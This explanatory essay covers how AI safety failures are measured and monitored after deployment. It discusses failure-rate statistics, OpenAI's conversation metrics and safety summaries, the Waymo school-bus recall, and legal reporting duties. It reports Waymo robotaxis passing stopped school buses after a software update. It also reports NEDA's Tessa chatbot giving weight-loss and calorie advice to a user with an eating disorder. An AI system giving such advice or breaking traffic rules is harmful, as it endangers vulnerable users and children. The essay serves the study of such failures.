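Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply with probability *p* in each relevant conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous reply in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who has seen no dangerous replies in *n* conversations can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

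To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

These trials have to be relevant, since a million conversations about recipes can't be used to judge how a chatbot treats suicidal users. With the detector described above, finding 30,000 users with explicit signs would mean screening about 21 million people for a week, then reading some 240,000 flagged conversations to pick out the true cases. The sample would still leave out everybody the detector missed, and those conversations may be the ones that went worst if the chatbot fails to recognize the same vague hints.

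Updates make this even harder, because a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. A company that changes its model every few weeks may never finish the count for any one version.

### OpenAI's figures from live use

OpenAI avoids part of this difficulty by comparing two versions of a model instead of trying to prove that failures are very rare. It estimated how often replies in live conversations did not fully comply with its taxonomies, the guides that define desired and undesired answers. The updated model gave such replies 65% less often than the GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and about 80% less often where users showed signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm, but it credits this to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

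False alarms distort this kind of comparison less than they distort an estimate of prevalence. If seven of every eight flagged conversations are harmless and both models handle them well, each model's measured failure rate is one eighth of its true rate, but the percentage reduction from one model to the other stays the same.

These are among the few figures any company has published about users' conversations on these subjects, and they suggest a real improvement. For psychosis and mania, the improvement was smaller than the 89% reduction implied by OpenAI's pre-release test against the same August model. A 65% reduction still leaves 35 of every 100 bad replies. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, the number of conversations or the margin of error, so outsiders can't work out how many users still receive a bad reply.

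OpenAI says that it will keep developing its taxonomies and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Suppose a taxonomy identifies 1,000 conversations in one year, and the chatbot handles 100 of them badly, a failure rate of 10%. If OpenAI widened the taxonomy the next year to include another 1,000, milder conversations, and the chatbot handled 20 of those badly, the overall rate would fall to 6% even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

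A definition is still worth improving, because the old one may have missed people who needed help. A company can keep its figures comparable by scoring a sample of conversations under both definitions whenever it changes one. It could also assign users at random to the old and new models during the same week, so that a change in who uses the chatbot isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

### Risk that builds up across conversations

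Scoring conversations one at a time can miss a danger that only appears when somebody reads them together. A user might write on Monday that they can't see a reason to go on, then ask on Thursday what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. The second question looks like a careful parent's unless the chatbot has access to the first conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for the purpose writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to write a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to other people.

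OpenAI reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The tests used difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they don't measure what happened to real users. The percentages also have no baseline, so readers can't tell how many unsafe replies remain. In ordinary conversations, people showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT noticeably more cautious about everyday questions.

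The notes reduce privacy because OpenAI has to keep a record of some of the most sensitive things a person can write. The record may also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. This average can hide serious mistakes. If every note had scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. A false note that a user has threatened someone could lead ChatGPT to treat that user's later questions with suspicion, and the user might never find out why.

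OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time", but its announcement doesn't specify how long or describe any way for users to read or correct them. A shorter period protects privacy better but makes it easier to miss a user who deteriorates over several weeks. Clinicians can advise on how long a warning sign stays relevant. Users should have some say in whether a company keeps the notes at all, and a setting that lets them see their own notes would at least give them a chance to object.

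### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Texas also requires them to stay stopped while the signals are on. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeatedly broke this rule.

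Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025, which reached most of the cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus was still displaying its signals.

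Waymo's cars had often detected the bus and begun to stop correctly, but the software then prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying still. Both aims were reasonable and had already been in the software. They conflicted only after Waymo changed another part of it, so checking the rules by themselves might not have revealed the problem.

Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a bus near children getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a formal recall in December, but the cars did not have to return to a garage because they already had the new software.

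The violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (2025) counted 19 and asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused. The district had recorded a twentieth violation by 1 December. By March 2026, it had issued 25 tickets since August, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations by late January.

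Waymo's recall report may help explain why the fix was not enough. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from before the update was complete. Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo hadn't traced them to the fault.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, found a different cause for one later case. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a worker in Michigan who helps Waymo's cars remotely. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

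The car failed to recognize that the rule applied because it acted on a false report about the bus's signals. Asking a person is a common safeguard in doubtful cases, but here the car was stationary until the person gave the wrong answer. A safer design might keep the car still unless the software and the remote worker agree that it can go, though it would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses.

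Five human drivers also illegally passed the bus that morning. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing their safety requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, not the totals. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) ordered Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

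Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Every car in a fleet can repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software, but a good fix also reaches every car within days.

The case is still open. In November 2026, NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Austin's tickets alone suggest the opposite, since 19 of the 25 had been recorded by 20 November. NHTSA is presumably also counting incidents elsewhere or ones that led to no ticket. The NTSB said in January that its investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

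Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness records what it did. Waymo could provide better evidence from its own recordings. If its cars met 2,000 stopped school buses a week, 15 weeks of term without a violation would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

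### Tessa after an upgrade

Waymo at least knew that it had changed its software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) says it did not know that the software had been changed in Tessa, the chatbot it promoted as it closed its helpline in 2023.

Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot, to help prevent eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) explains that the version they tested could give only a limited set of answers, which people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers.

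In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with such disorders. Its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more details, it told her how much weight she could lose each week and how far to cut her calories. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, though it would be ordinary for many people. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

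NEDA and Cass disagree about who had approved the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and wouldn't have approved them. Whoever is right, the researchers' tests were no longer evidence about the chatbot people were using. The standard that Tessa should give only answers written by experts lapsed because the new software could produce other answers, though nobody responsible for the standard had withdrawn it.

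The upgrade may not explain all the problems with Tessa. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this text was one of the prewritten answers, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. A dated record of every answer and every change would have quickly shown where the text came from. Rauws also described a second problem, with the generative feature, in early 2023, which Cass corrected. Thompson said she didn't know which event he meant.

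These were warnings that somebody should have tested the whole system again. Maxwell's opening question was a very predictable one for such a chatbot, so asking Tessa a short list of standard questions after each change might well have revealed the fault. The same precaution applies to a robot if its developers can replace its rules while it is running. A contract can also forbid the supplier from installing an update until the organisation responsible for the standard has seen the test results.

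Outsiders don't know how much harm Tessa did. About 2,500 people had used it, but according to Maxwell, as reported by Gizmodo, outsiders can't tell how many received the dieting advice. NEDA learned of the problem from a user who recognised the advice as bad and knew whom to tell, but someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have followed it.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The law increasingly requires companies to look for failures instead of waiting for a complaint. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, must keep records. They must also, as Tamponi and colleagues explain, monitor performance after deployment with tools they defined during development. Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if somebody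 has died. A serious incident can be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report an incident that injured nobody.

Under the Act's original 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may no longer hold.

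In the United States, the duties depend on the product. Manufacturers of medical devices have had to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration since 1984. They now have 30 days to report that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. But whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that offers a chatbot for general conversation may have no such duty, even if many people ask it about chest pain.

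For cars, NHTSA can demand records and reports under federal law, and its letter to Waymo warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if the company failed to answer. This power was important in the school bus case because none of the violations in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so a system that collected only crash reports would have missed them. Texas lawmakers also told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for driverless cars. From the end of May 2026, these rules require a company to certify in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law before the state authorises them to carry passengers. Waymo might have signed this in good faith in July 2025, before the update that led its cars to pass the buses.

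New York and California have passed laws about companion chatbots. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025 and requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, including referrals to crisis services. Neither crisis requirement is aimed at a fault like Tessa's, since a user who receives dieting advice may not have mentioned suicide or self-harm.

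From 1 July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots have made. This will give the public a figure that companies have rarely published, but it will be hard to interpret. An operator with a million users and the detector described earlier would make 11,410 referrals in a week. Of these, 9,985 would go to people who had shown no explicit signs of planning suicide, and the total would leave out 75 people who had shown such signs but received no referral.
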